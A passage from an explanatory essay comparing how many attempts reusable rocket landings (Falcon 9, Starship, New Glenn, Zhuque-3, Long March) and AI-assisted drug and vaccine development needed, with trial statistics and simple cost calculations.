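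In 2007 Behçet Açıkmeşe and Scott Ploen, who were working on Mars landings at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, published a way round this. They introduced a second quantity, Γ, which stands for the thrust the engine is burning fuel for, and replaced the limits on thrust with two looser conditions:

|*T*| ≤ Γ and *T*min ≤ Γ ≤ *T*max

These conditions fill in the gap, but they also allow impossible plans in which the booster burns fuel for more thrust than it produces. Açıkmeşe and Ploen proved that, under mild assumptions, the plan that uses the least fuel never does this. It keeps |*T*| equal to Γ throughout, so the solution to the easy problem also solves the hard one.

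The equations are still nonlinear because they contain *T*/*m*, and both thrust and mass change during the descent. The researchers instead used thrust per unit of mass and the logarithm of the mass as variables, which makes the equations of motion linear but requires a small approximation in the thrust limits. The computer then divides the descent into short time steps and solves for all of them together. Standard methods either find the best plan or determine that none exists within a predictable number of calculation steps, so the booster can run them in flight.

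Lars Blackmore, who had worked on the method at the laboratory, later led the landing work at SpaceX and wrote in 2016 that its boosters used convex optimisation on board. This probably reduced the number of attempts SpaceX needed. The first booster that aimed at the ship, in January 2015, reached it, although the ship was smaller than a football pitch and the booster had come back from the edge of space. But the faults that destroyed SpaceX's boosters were an empty hydraulic tank and a sticky valve, which better guidance couldn't fix. Rockets can also land upright without the method, as the DC-X, an experimental American rocket, did on its first short hop in 1993. The method matters most when a rocket must hit a small target with little fuel to spare.

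### Starship

Starship is SpaceX's attempt to reuse a whole rocket. It stands over 120 metres tall. Its booster has 33 engines, and its upper stage, called the ship, must survive a return from orbit. SpaceX wants to catch both stages with mechanical arms on the launch tower, so neither needs landing legs.

The company tested early ships alone from December 2020, dropping them from about ten kilometres. Four exploded, one of them after it had landed, before the fifth landed safely in May 2021. The complete rocket then flew fifteen times by the end of November 2026:

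| Flight | Main aim | Result | Main correction, or change on the next flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, April 2023 | Clear the pad and fly most of the way round the Earth | Engines failed, the rocket spun and blew up, the pad was a wreck | Water-cooled steel plate under the rocket |
| 2, November 2023 | Light the ship's engines before separation | Stages separated, then both exploded | Better filters in the booster's oxygen supply |
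| 3, March 2024 | Reach nearly orbital speed and return | Reached it, but both stages broke up on the way down | More thrusters to stop the ship rolling |
| 4, June 2024 | Bring both stages down gently at sea | Succeeded, though a flap partly burned through | Stronger heat shield |
| 5, October 2024 | Catch the booster | Succeeded at the first try | Strengthened booster |
| 6, November 2024 | Catch it again, relight a ship engine in space | Damage to the tower ruled out the catch, the engine relit | Protection for the tower's sensors |
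| 7, January 2025 | Fly a redesigned ship and release dummy satellites | Booster caught, ship lost after a leak and fire | New fuel lines and more vents |
| 8, March 2025 | Same | Booster caught, ship lost after an engine failure | Tighter engine joints |
| 9, May 2025 | Same, with a used booster | Both stages lost | New part in the ship's fuel tank, gentler booster descent |
| 10, August 2025 | Same | Main aims met | Changes to the heat shield |
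| 11, October 2025 | Repeat with some tiles removed | Main aims met | New version of the rocket and a new pad |
| 12, May 2026 | Fly the new version | Ship splashed down gently, booster lost | Booster's return burn worked |
| 13, July 2026 | Same, with working satellites | Ship survived its splashdown, booster lost | Booster splashed down under control |
| 14, September 2026 | Reach orbit | Reached it and released 26 satellites, but came down early | Full-length flight |
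| 15, November 2026 | Catch both stages | Ship caught, booster came down at sea | Repeat planned for mid-December |

Starship first reached orbit on flight 14, but SpaceX had made fewer than fourteen attempts to get there. On most flights from flight 3 onwards, it deliberately stopped just short of orbital speed so that a failed ship would fall into the ocean by itself. Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test, booster fails to return* (2026) reports that flight 14 ended early because one of the ship's engines had shut down during the climb.

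On flight 15, the ship spent over 22 hours in space before the tower caught it. PBS News' *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms* (2026) calls this the first capture of a Starship flying back from space. SpaceX canceled the booster's catch because of safety concerns, according to Cosmic Log's *Starship soars, but SpaceX misses out on booster catch* (2026). Xinhua reports that the booster splashed down offshore, while PBS News reports that it exploded. SpaceX has recovered each stage, but never both from the same launch.

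SpaceX had accepted some of these losses in advance. Musk gave the first flight roughly even odds of reaching its target and said that clearing the pad would count as a success. SpaceX had no way to recover the ships on flights 3 to 6, so when one was destroyed early, the company lost only the data it would have collected. To find the design's limits, engineers on several later flights removed heat-shield tiles or brought the booster down at a harsher angle than necessary.

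On flight 1, the engines dug a crater in the pad and threw chunks of concrete across the site. Engineers had already started building a steel plate to protect the pad, but they judged from a ground firing at about half thrust that bare concrete would survive one launch. The plate was nearly ready, so waiting a few months or making a better estimate would have prevented the damage.

Starship flights 7, 8 and 9 were setbacks too, because the redesigned ship failed to do what the older one had already done. On flight 7, the ship vibrated several times more strongly than in ground tests, which opened leaks in its fuel system. Flight 8 ended at nearly the same point for a different reason. SpaceX had hoped for as many as 25 flights in 2025 and made five. A ship blew up on a test stand that June, and a ground test in November damaged a booster beyond use. Flying early gave the company many chances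 to learn, but each big redesign also brought new faults.

SpaceX caught the Starship booster on flight 5 and the ship on flight 15, both on the first attempt. It had already practised the same manoeuvres over open sea with earlier vehicles.

### New Glenn

Blue Origin, owned by Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, was much more cautious. It announced New Glenn, a large rocket with a reusable booster, in September 2016 and did not launch it until January 2025. The rocket reached orbit on that first flight, but the booster was lost when its engines did not restart properly. Blue Origin then changed how propellant reached the engines, and the second booster landed on a ship on 13 November 2025. The company flew that booster again in April 2026, according to *In a surprise launch, China debuts another big rocket designed for reusability*.

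Blue Origin had practised vertical landings for years with New Shepard, a smaller rocket that only goes to the edge of space and back and lands from much lower speeds. Astronomy's *China catches its first reusable booster* dates the smaller rocket's first landing to 23 November 2015, a month before the Falcon 9's. New Shepard's booster had crashed on the previous flight, in April 2015, after losing hydraulic pressure.

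On 28 May 2026, a week before its planned launch, a New Glenn exploded on its pad at Cape Canaveral during an engine test (Spaceflight Now, *Blue Origin’s New Glenn rocket explodes during prelaunch testing at Cape Canaveral*, 2026). The first analysis pointed to the rear of the first stage (Xinhua, *Blue Origin to adopt new launch approach*, 2026). Blue Origin has only one launch site for the rocket, and it chose to rebuild the pad to a different design. It hoped to fly again before the end of the year, but the target has slipped to January (EconoTimes, *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports*, 2026). If Blue Origin meets that target, the rocket will have been grounded for over seven months after one failed ground test, more than twice the average gap between Starship flights.

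### The Chinese rockets

The private company LandSpace flew a test stage to 350 metres in January 2024 and above 10 kilometres that September, shutting its engine down and restarting it in the air. It then fired a complete first stage on the ground. Its Zhuque-3 rocket reached orbit on its first flight, on 3 December 2025, but the booster crashed. According to a designer quoted in China in Space's *Zhuque-3 Booster Should Land for First Time in 2026, LandSpace Says*, the landing burn failed 17 seconds before touchdown.

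LandSpace used fewer engines for the landing burn and improved the booster's heat protection. On the second flight, in August 2026, the booster landed on its legs at the planned site in Gansu province. *Scientific American* counted this as a successful landing and recovery, but a fire after touchdown weakened a leg and the booster fell over. The flight met the standard for landing a booster, but not for recovering one that could fly again.

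A state-built rocket, the Long March 12A, also reached orbit in December 2025 and lost its booster. Another, the Long March 10B, put a satellite into orbit on 10 July 2026, and its booster came down into a net on a ship. Billings (2026), in *China’s long march to reusable rocketry hits another milestone*, writes that nobody else had achieved such a flawless recovery on a vehicle's first launch.

The Long March 10B had a close rehearsal, though. In February 2026, engineers launched a stage from the same rocket family and steered it to a gentle splashdown in the South China Sea, Space Daily reports. A recovery team then lifted it out of the water, according to CGTN (2026), so the engineers could examine it.

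The net also made the landing easier. Williams (2026) explains in *China Successfully Tests Reusable Long March-10B* that a hook on the booster catches tensioned cables, which absorb its remaining speed, while other cables steady it against wind and waves. The designers put much of the heavy equipment and part of the margin for error on the ship, where weight didn't matter, and the booster can hit the net even if it is some way off target.

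### Why later rockets needed fewer attempts

The fairest comparison counts attempts to land on a ship, pad, tower or net after a launch to orbit or nearly to orbit:

| Booster | First attempt | First success | Attempts | Including ocean descents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9 | January 2015 | December 2015 | 3 | 8 |
| Starship | October 2024 | October 2024 | 1 | 4 |
| New Glenn | January 2025 | November 2025 | 2 | 2 |
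| Zhuque-3 | December 2025 | August 2026 | 2 | 2 |
| Long March 12A | December 2025 | Not yet | 1 so far | 1 so far |
| Long March 10B | July 2026 | July 2026 | 1 | 2, with the February test |

Excluding the ocean descents, the newcomers' advantage is small. If every attempt had an even chance of success, one team in four would need three or more, so a difference between three attempts and two could be luck. Including the ocean descents, the difference is large and probably real, because SpaceX used them to learn things that later teams could take for granted.

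Knowing that a landing was possible can't explain much by itself. Ars Technica's *The floodgates are open after another Chinese company lands a reusable rocket* (2026) notes that ten years passed before a second American company landed a booster from an orbital launch. But the knowledge did persuade people to pay for the attempt. Dai Zheng, the Zhuque-3's chief designer, left China's main state rocket developer for LandSpace in 2016 partly because of SpaceX's example.

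Knowing how to do it probably helped more. SpaceX's videos showed that steering fins and a burn just before touchdown worked, and the mathematics of landing was in public journals. Dong Kai, Dai's deputy, said on a podcast that Falcon 9 was a configuration already "tested by engineering", according to BNN Bloomberg. A team that copies a proven layout can skip dead ends such as the parachutes, but it still has to find the faults in its own engines, pipes and valves. New Glenn lost its first booster when its engines failed to restart, and Zhuque-3 lost one to abnormal combustion.

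More testing before the first launch also contributed, most clearly for the Long March 10B. Testing can't be the whole explanation, since SpaceX had flown Grasshopper before its first ocean descents and LandSpace still lost a booster after its 10-kilometre flight. There are too few rockets to tell how much each cause contributed. Starship also complicates the comparison, because by then SpaceX was learning from its own Falcon 9.

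### Time and money

Fewer attempts did not mean a faster project. SpaceX presented the first version of what became Starship in September 2016, the same month that Blue Origin announced New Glenn. Starship's booster first returned successfully after eight years and five flights, and New Glenn's after nine years and two flights. New Glenn reached orbit in a little over eight years and Starship in ten, but Starship is much larger and also has a reusable upper stage. The Shuttle took nine years from approval to its first orbital flight. Blue Origin and NASA spent most of their development time before the first launch, while SpaceX spent more of its time between launches.

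Development costs are harder to compare, because the companies publish little and the rockets differ greatly in size. The Shuttle cost roughly 10 billion dollars to develop, at the prices of the time. SpaceX reported spending about 390 million dollars to develop the Falcon 1 and the first Falcon 9, while NASA's cost model had predicted well over a billion for the Falcon 9 alone. Musk later estimated that making the booster reusable cost a billion dollars or more. Blue Origin said in 2021 that it had invested over 2.5 billion dollars in New Glenn. SpaceX had spent about 5 billion dollars on Starship and its launch site by the end of 2023, when Starship had made only two of its fifteen flights.

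A simple calculation shows when it pays to fly early. If each attempt costs *C*, and more analysis would raise the chance of success from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the analysis saves money on average only if it costs less than

*C* × (1/*p*₁ − 1/*p*₂)

Analysis that raises an attempt's chance of success from 25% to 50% saves two attempts on average. If each attempt costs 100 million dollars, the analysis is worth up to 200 million. If each costs 2 million, as a landing trial might when a customer has already paid for the launch, the analysis is worth at most 4 million, and it makes more sense to try the landing and see what breaks. For the Shuttle, a failed attempt would have killed two people and destroyed the only orbiter fit for space, so almost any amount of analysis was worthwhile.

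The calculation holds only if a team can afford to fail. Falcon 1 reached orbit on a fourth rocket that Musk had not budgeted for, and another failure would probably have put SpaceX out of business. Dai told Chinese state television that SpaceX could absorb huge losses while testing Starship because it had generous backers, and that LandSpace could not yet do the same.

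## New drugs: from designed molecule to approved medicine

Drug developers may wait years to learn whether a drug works, because they have to give it to patients and see what happens to the illness, whereas rocket engineers usually know within hours whether a flight has worked. Before testing a drug in patients, developers repeatedly make and test molecules in the laboratory, which is much faster and cheaper. Better design has shortened this laboratory stage a great deal but has had much less effect on the trials in people.

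### Making and testing molecules

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, called the target, and changing what it does. Chemists often start by screening a large collection of ready-made molecules, sometimes more than a million, for a few that stick to the target. They then make new versions of these and test whether each one binds more tightly, dissolves, resists being broken down by the liver and avoids affecting other proteins. Improving one property often worsens another, so they need many rounds, each commonly taking one or two months. A common estimate is that they make about 2,500 molecules over four or five years for each clinical candidate, a molecule good enough to try in people.

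Structure-based design can reduce the number of attempts. Researchers work out the shape of the target protein, usually by crystallizing it and recording how the crystals scatter X-rays. Chemists then look for a pocket in the protein and design a molecule to fit it. They make the molecule and repeat the X-ray measurement with it in place to see how accurately they predicted the fit.

The flu drug zanamivir was an early success for this method. In 1983 Australian researchers published the structure of neuraminidase, an enzyme that flu viruses need in order to spread. Chemists already knew a molecule that blocked it weakly. Calculations suggested that the enzyme's pocket had room for a larger, positively charged group at one position, and in 1993 Mark von Itzstein and colleagues reported that this change made the molecule bind thousands of times more tightly. They had needed to make only a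 handful of new molecules. But the drug is poorly absorbed from the gut, which nobody could have predicted from the enzyme's structure, so patients have to inhale it. American regulators did not approve it until 1999.

Chemists can also calculate how tightly a molecule should bind before they make it. The calculation is difficult because binding depends exponentially on energy:

*K* = exp(Δ*G*/*RT*)

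*K* is the concentration at which the drug occupies half of the target molecules, so a smaller *K* means tighter binding. Δ*G* is the energy change on binding, which is negative, and *RT* is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole at room temperature. Good simulations typically get Δ*G* wrong by about one kilocalorie per mole, which makes the estimate of *K* wrong by a factor of exp(1/0.6), or about five. Chemists can use such a method to discard most bad candidates, but they still have to make the best ones to find out which works. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, the American company Nimbus used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds on the way to zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug. That is several times as many compounds as a project usually makes.

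Companies that design molecules with AI report making far fewer of them. In 2020 the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner Sumitomo Dainippon announced DSP-1181, a candidate drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, after making fewer than 350 molecules in a year. Insilico Medicine, another AI drug company, reports that its programmes from 2021 to 2024 each took 60 to 200 molecules and 12 to 18 months. The usual 2,500 is roughly 7 to 40 times as many. The time fell by a factor of only three or four, because chemists still need weeks to make and test each batch.

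The companies chose both the programmes and the baseline, so the true reduction is probably smaller. A drug candidate that took fewer molecules to find can still fail. Sumitomo, for example, dropped DSP-1181 after its first trial in people.

### Antibodies designed from scratch

AI has reduced the number of attempts most for antibodies, the proteins that the immune system uses to recognise viruses and other foreign material. Drug companies usually find new antibodies by immunising animals or by searching very large collections of random variants. Until recently, designing them from scratch by computer was hardly an improvement, because researchers had to test thousands to millions of designs to find one that worked.

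Chai Discovery's *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) describes Chai-2, a model that lets researchers test far fewer antibody designs to find one that binds to its target. Researchers gave it 52 targets and made at most 20 designs for each. About 16% of the designs bound to their targets, and Chai Discovery reports that almost half of the targets had at least one hit. The company puts the hit rates of earlier methods below 0.1%. The whole process, including laboratory tests, took under two weeks.

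If every design had a 16% chance of success whatever its target, 20 designs would produce at least one hit for 97% of targets (1 − 0.84^20). Only about half of the targets had one, so the model must have worked much better on some targets than on others. For a difficult target, another 20 designs might achieve little until someone improves the model.

Later models have probably narrowed this gap. In November 2025 Nabla Bio, an American company, reported that its JAM-2 model had produced binding antibodies for all 16 targets it tried. But binding is only the first of many properties a drug needs.

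Computer scores are also an unreliable substitute for laboratory tests. *Agent-guided epitope excision enables economical de novo binder design* (2026) compares several ways of dividing the work of protein design between a person and an AI agent. Designs scored best on the computer's measure when a person chose which part of the target to aim at and the agent did the rest. The researchers then made 5,000 designs, 1,250 from each of four arms of the study, and mixed them in one pool. They repeatedly selected the proteins that stuck to the target, so that good binders became more common in the pool. Of the designs that became more common, 105 came from the arm in which the agent worked alone, compared with 67 from the arm in which a person chose the part of the target.

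Feedback from the laboratory can make up for a poor first guess. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), AI agents designed aptamers, short strands of genetic material that fold up and bind to a target. They submitted about 1,000 candidates per round, and these shares of the designs tested against each target succeeded:

| Target | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
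|---|---|---|---|
| Thrombin, a blood-clotting protein | 0% (0 of 167) | 26% (54 of 208) | 42% (131 of 311) |
| Myoglobin, a muscle protein | 10% (20 of 196) | 4% (9 of 244) | 34% (184 of 549) |

All the thrombin designs failed in the first round because they stuck to short pieces of DNA at their own ends, which were there only so the laboratory could copy them. The dip for myoglobin in the second round came from a stricter test, which excluded strands that stuck to almost anything. The researchers discovered both problems only by running the experiments, but two more rounds were enough to get far better results. The agents also had better software from the second round on, so feedback doesn't account for the whole improvement.

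Even if this loop took no time, drug development would still be slow. *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026), by IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, gives a median of ten years for clinical development in 2025. Adding four and a half years for finding the molecule and one for safety tests in animals brings the total to about fifteen and a half years. Finding the molecule instantly would cut that to eleven years, making development only 1.4 times as fast.

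### What only trials in people can reveal

Doctors can adjust the dose during trials, but if the molecule itself is wrong, chemists have to start again with another. It therefore makes sense to count each candidate that enters trials as one full-scale attempt, even though trials have several stages.

Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, and lasts several months. Doctors raise the dose in steps to find out how much people can tolerate, and take blood samples to see how quickly the body absorbs and removes the drug. Animal tests don't always predict how people will react. In London in 2006, six volunteers received TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates immune cells, at one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. Within hours all six were critically ill, though they survived. Researchers later found that the protein the antibody acts on is present on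 one type of immune cell in people but missing from the same cells in those monkeys.

In Phase 2, up to several hundred patients take the drug, and doctors look for signs that it helps. A wrong theory of the disease tends to show up at this stage. Merck's verubecestat blocked an enzyme that produces amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In a combined Phase 2 and Phase 3 trial with almost 2,000 patients, the drug lowered amyloid in the spinal fluid by well over half, but patients taking it declined as fast as those on placebo. The molecule worked as designed, but blocking the enzyme didn't help people who were already ill, so a molecule that fit the enzyme more tightly would not have helped either.

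Phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in roughly 300 to 3,000 patients, sometimes many more, over one to four years. They can reveal harm that smaller trials miss. Pfizer's torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol by about 70%, which doctors expected to prevent heart attacks. In a trial of 15,000 people, 93 of those who took it died, compared with 59 in the comparison group, and Pfizer stopped developing the drug in December 2006.

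The size of a trial depends on what the doctors want to find out. To have a good chance of detecting a benefit, they need about this many patients in each group:

patients per group ≈ 16 × (*σ*/*δ*)²

Here *δ* is the average difference the drug makes and *σ* is how much patients vary. A drug with twice the effect therefore needs a quarter as many patients, so a better designer could make trials smaller. But a stronger benefit doesn't make rare side effects easier to detect. If a drug seriously harms one person in a thousand, a trial with 300 people on the drug has only a 26% chance of including at least one such case, while a trial with 3,000 has a 95% chance.

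Enrolling more patients can shorten some trials. If one patient in a hundred has a heart attack each year, 10,000 patients will have as many in one year as 1,000 will in ten. But finding out what a drug does after a year of treatment requires treating someone for a year. Cancers also take time to return, and scarred lungs take time to get worse. Amodei allows for minimum durations like these. A reliable early sign in the blood or on a scan can sometimes stand in for the final result, but a sign that looks reliable can mislead, as torcetrapib's effect on cholesterol did.

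### How many candidates one approval takes

The American trade group BIO and two data companies calculated how often candidates passed each stage between 2011 and 2020. About 52% completed Phase 1, 28.9% of those completed Phase 2, 57.8% of the remainder completed Phase 3, and regulators approved 90.6% of the drugs that companies then submitted. A candidate entering trials therefore had this chance of approval:

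0.52 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 ≈ 0.079

By the 1/*p* rule, that is about 13 candidates per approval. If 85% had passed Phase 1 and nothing else had changed, the chance of approval would have been 0.129, and each approval would have taken about 8 candidates.

Newer figures are worse. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives rates of 47%, 28%, 55% and 92% for 2014 to 2023, which multiply to 6.7%, or about 15 candidates per approval. On these figures, raising one rate at a time to 85% would have very different effects:

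| Improvement | Chance of approval | Candidates entering Phase 1 per approval | Candidates entering Phase 2 per approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 15.0 | 7.1 |
| Phase 1 success rises to 85% | 12.0% | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Phase 2 success rises to 85% | 20.2% | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| Phase 3 success rises to 85% | 10.3% | 9.7 | 4.6 |

Phase 1 improvements help less than they seem to, as the last column shows. A company with a better Phase 1 record starts fewer candidates, but it still has to put seven of them through Phase 2 for each approval, and the later phases cost much more. To need fewer than seven, it has to choose targets that play an important role in the disease.

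Many companies also test different molecules for different diseases at the same time, so these 15 candidates don't represent successive rounds. A failure in one programme may be of little use to another.

Success rates partly reflect business decisions, so a falling rate doesn't necessarily mean worse drugs. Norstella reports that Phase 1 success fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in recent years, partly because companies now use early measurements of a drug's effect to abandon weak candidates before spending money on Phase 2. Norstella also cites harder diseases and competition, which leads companies to drop drugs that probably work but would come third to market. A company with only one product has the opposite incentive and may continue developing a doubtful drug.

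### The clinical record of AI-discovered drugs

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) gave the first widely quoted estimates, of 80 to 90% success in Phase 1 and about 40% in Phase 2. The Phase 1 figure came from 21 successes in 24 completed trials. Even with so few trials, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference from the industry average. The Phase 2 figure came from four successes in ten trials. If AI made no difference and the true rate were 28%, ten trials would still produce four or more successes about 30% of the time.

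The count also used a loose definition, which covered computer-designed molecules, old drugs for which a computer had suggested a new use, and vaccines. Many of the designed molecules acted on targets already known from other drugs to be fairly safe, which makes Phase 1 easier to pass.

A more carefully checked comparison gives a similar result. Roland (2026), in *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs*, reports a Phase 1 success rate of 75% over the latest three years for AI-enabled programmes at small companies, well above the rate at similar companies without AI. The two groups did about equally well in Phase 2, which is mildly encouraging, because if AI were only helping weak candidates through Phase 1, more of the AI-enabled programmes should have failed in Phase 2. The sample is small, though, and Roland found no improvement across the industry as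 a whole. If the 75% rate held up and later phases matched Norstella's averages, an approval would take about nine candidates instead of fifteen.

No AI-discovered drug had full approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Several have produced results in patients:

| Drug and condition | What AI contributed | Latest trial | Result |
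|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Helped choose a molecule for a known target | Phase 3, 693 and 1,108 people | About 70% had clear or almost clear skin, against about 12% on placebo |
| Rentosertib, scarring of the lungs | Chose the target and designed the molecule | Phase 2a, 71 people | Lung capacity rose by 98 ml on the top dose and fell by 20 ml on placebo |
| GB-0895, severe asthma | Improved an antibody for a known target | Phase 3, two trials of 786 people planned | Expected from late 2028 |
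| REC-994, malformed blood vessels in the brain | Found a new use for an existing molecule | Phase 2, 62 people | Early signs of benefit did not last, dropped in 2025 |
| BEN-2293, eczema | Helped choose the target | Phase 2a, 91 people | Did not relieve itching or inflammation |
| VRG50635, motor neurone disease | Identified the candidate | Early-stage trial | Failed |

Zasocitinib has the strongest results. Takeda, which bought the drug from Nimbus, also compared it with apremilast, an older pill, in its two Phase 3 trials (Takeda, 2026). Apremilast cleared or almost cleared the skin of about 30% of patients. Zasocitinib later outperformed Sotyktu, a newer drug that acts on the same target. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 14% on Sotyktu,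 and that the FDA should decide in mid-March 2027.

AI's contribution to this is less clear. Nimbus relied heavily on physics, and its research president, Peter Tummino, said that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use". Sotyktu's approval in 2022 had also confirmed that blocking this target helps people with psoriasis, so zasocitinib avoided much of the uncertainty behind most Phase 2 failures.

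The trials suggest that a large benefit may do little to shorten Phase 3. Takeda enrolled 1,801 patients, although roughly ten in each group would have given it a good chance of showing that the drug worked, since about 70% of patients responded to the drug and 12% to placebo. Under a shared guideline, regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan want about 1,500 people to take a drug for a long-term illness before approval, including 100 for at least a year, so that side effects can be detected. Nimbus identified the molecule in 2020, so a decision in March 2027 would come about seven years later.

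Rentosertib is a better test of whether AI can find a good target. Insilico's software picked the protein TNIK, which a lead investigator says nobody had linked to lung scarring before. The company says it needed fewer than 80 molecules to find a drug that blocks TNIK. The 12-week Phase 2a result looks promising, as REC-994 did at first, but it comes from groups of only about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could shift the average. A Phase 3 trial began in September 2026 and should enrol about 320 patients in China, each treated for a year. The main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry.

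By then, rentosertib will have spent about eight years in trials, after Insilico took about 18 months to get from choosing a target to a drug candidate. Bilodeau (2026) warns in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that the early advantage of AI drugs may not hold up in further testing. There are still too few Phase 3 results to tell.

### Eroom's law

The drug industry's history is a reason for caution about better laboratory tools. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, halved about every nine years from 1950, a total decline of about 80-fold, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, after the law that describes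 the rapid improvement of computer chips. They pointed out that over part of the same period, new methods had let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many molecules a year, and reading DNA had become more than a billion times faster.

"Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency" proposes several explanations. The first, which it calls the "better than the Beatles" problem, is that a new drug has to improve on all the good older ones, which become cheap when their patents expire. Regulators also demand more evidence after each safety scandal and rarely relax the rules later. Companies may simply have spent too freely when profits were high. Finally, the industry may have relied too heavily on screening molecules against isolated proteins, when many older drugs were found by watching what a substance did in an animal or a patient.

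Scannell and Jim Bosley examined the last idea with a mathematical model in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). They treated drug discovery as a search for rare good molecules using an imperfect test, and measured the test's quality by how closely its results correlate with what happens in patients. A change of 0.1 in that correlation could matter as much as testing ten or a hundred times as many molecules. When the test is poor, screening more molecules mostly finds more that do well in the test but not in patients. This could explain why laboratories became more productive while the industry as a whole did not.

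Failure rates help to separate these explanations. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, combined studies going back to 1963 and found that 80 to 91% of candidates entering trials had failed, with the highest rates in the 2000s and 2010s. The number of candidates per approval therefore roughly doubled, from about five to about eleven, while spending per approval rose far more. Most of Eroom's law must therefore come from higher spending per candidate, including work on molecules that never reached trials, rather than from more failures in people. Stricter rules and larger trials fit this pattern. But the number of attempts did not fall, despite decades of better chemistry.

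Filipova and colleagues attribute 77% of the failures to biological causes, such as side effects or lack of benefit, and the rest to business decisions or undisclosed reasons. They blame much of this on animal tests. Some of them have an interest in that conclusion because they work for groups that oppose such tests or for firms that sell alternatives, but TGN1412 shows that the problem is real.

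The decline seems to have stopped around 2010, when the number of approvals per dollar began to rise modestly. Better choice of targets probably contributed. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024) that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetics linked the target to the disease. Some people are born with a weaker version of a target protein, so genetic studies can suggest what a drug that weakens it would do. Pfizer also raised its Phase 2 success rate from 19% to 53% by using biomarkers, measurable signs of what a drug is doing in the body, according to *Challenges and potential of using digital biomarkers in healthcare and clinical trials*. Some of that improvement may have come from dropping risky programmes, but it is still evidence that better judgement can reduce the number of failures in human trials.

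Regulators have also accepted less evidence. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* reports that the average number of trials behind each approval fell from 3.41 in 2016 to 1.39 in 2024. In 2024, more than two thirds of the approved products relied on a single trial. Much of the fall came from the change in the standard of proof, so it does not show that drug design became more than twice as efficient.

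Sources disagree on whether drug development became more productive in 2025. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the productivity gains of earlier years did not continue, because trials took longer and the average gap between one trial and the next grew by three months. Applied Clinical Trials (2026), citing the same research, reports that productivity improved because more late-stage trials succeeded. The difference may come from how productivity was measured. Neither source suggests that drugs are reaching patients faster.

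### The first mRNA vaccines

The first COVID-19 vaccines show how fast a project can go when design takes almost no time and money is plentiful. An mRNA vaccine contains genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a harmless piece of a virus, so the immune system learns to recognise the virus. To target a new virus, scientists mostly have to change the sequence of the instructions.

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Two days later, the American company Moderna and the National Institutes of Health finalized the sequence of their vaccine. They could move this quickly because of years of earlier work. Researchers studying related coronaviruses had found that two small changes hold the spike protein in the shape it has before the virus infects a cell, which is the shape the immune system needs to recognize. Others had learned how to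 get mRNA into cells without provoking too strong an immune reaction.

The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on 16 March, and the Phase 3 trial, with about 30,000 people, began on 27 July. The FDA authorised emergency use on 18 December, 342 days after the genome was published. Designing the sequence had taken two of those days, so designing it instantly would have saved less than 1% of the time.

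COVID-19 vaccines took an average of seven months from the start of trials to authorisation, while the median development time for vaccines approved in the previous five years was more than nine years. Companies saved most of this time by overlapping the trial phases and building factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked, with governments covering much of the risk. Volunteers were also easy to find. So a large part of the usual ten years for a new medicine is spent waiting for money, patients and decisions, and better organisation could shorten that wait.

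Other waits remained. In Moderna's trial, people received two doses 28 days apart, and doctors counted infections only from 14 days after the second dose. They then had to wait for enough people to catch COVID-19 in ordinary life. In the trial of the vaccine from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech, 170 people did, 8 of them in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. As the groups were almost equal in size, the vaccine's efficacy was

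1 − 8/162 ≈ 95%

If the virus had been rarer, the same trial would have taken longer. The FDA also wanted at least half of the participants to have been observed for two months after their last dose, because most serious vaccine side effects appear within that time.

In hindsight, Moderna's sequence was right on the first attempt, and the company could have started vaccinating people in the spring. But early trials still influenced which vaccine and dose people received. Moderna tried three doses in Phase 1 and chose the middle one because the highest caused more side effects. BioNTech and Pfizer tested several versions of their vaccine and picked one that older people tolerated better.

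A third company, CureVac, which is also German, used the same stabilised spike protein in its mRNA vaccine, but the vaccine was only about 48% effective in a trial with about 40,000 people. CureVac had used unmodified mRNA, which people tolerated only at a low dose, and new variants of the virus were spreading by then. Scientists still disagree about how much each factor mattered. Before the trials, many experts would have found it hard to predict which of the three vaccines would disappoint.

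Some scientists proposed a faster test, vaccinating healthy young volunteers and then infecting them on purpose. This could have given results within weeks, because doctors wouldn't have had to wait for chance infections. The first deliberate infections with the virus began only in March 2021, in London, and involved no vaccine. Such a trial couldn't have shown how well a vaccine protects the elderly, and it would have been far too small to find rare side effects. Even the Phase 3 trials were too small to find some of these. The mRNA vaccines cause inflammation of the heart in about one of every several tens of thousands of recipients, mostly young men. Doctors noticed this in the spring of 2021, after many millions of doses.

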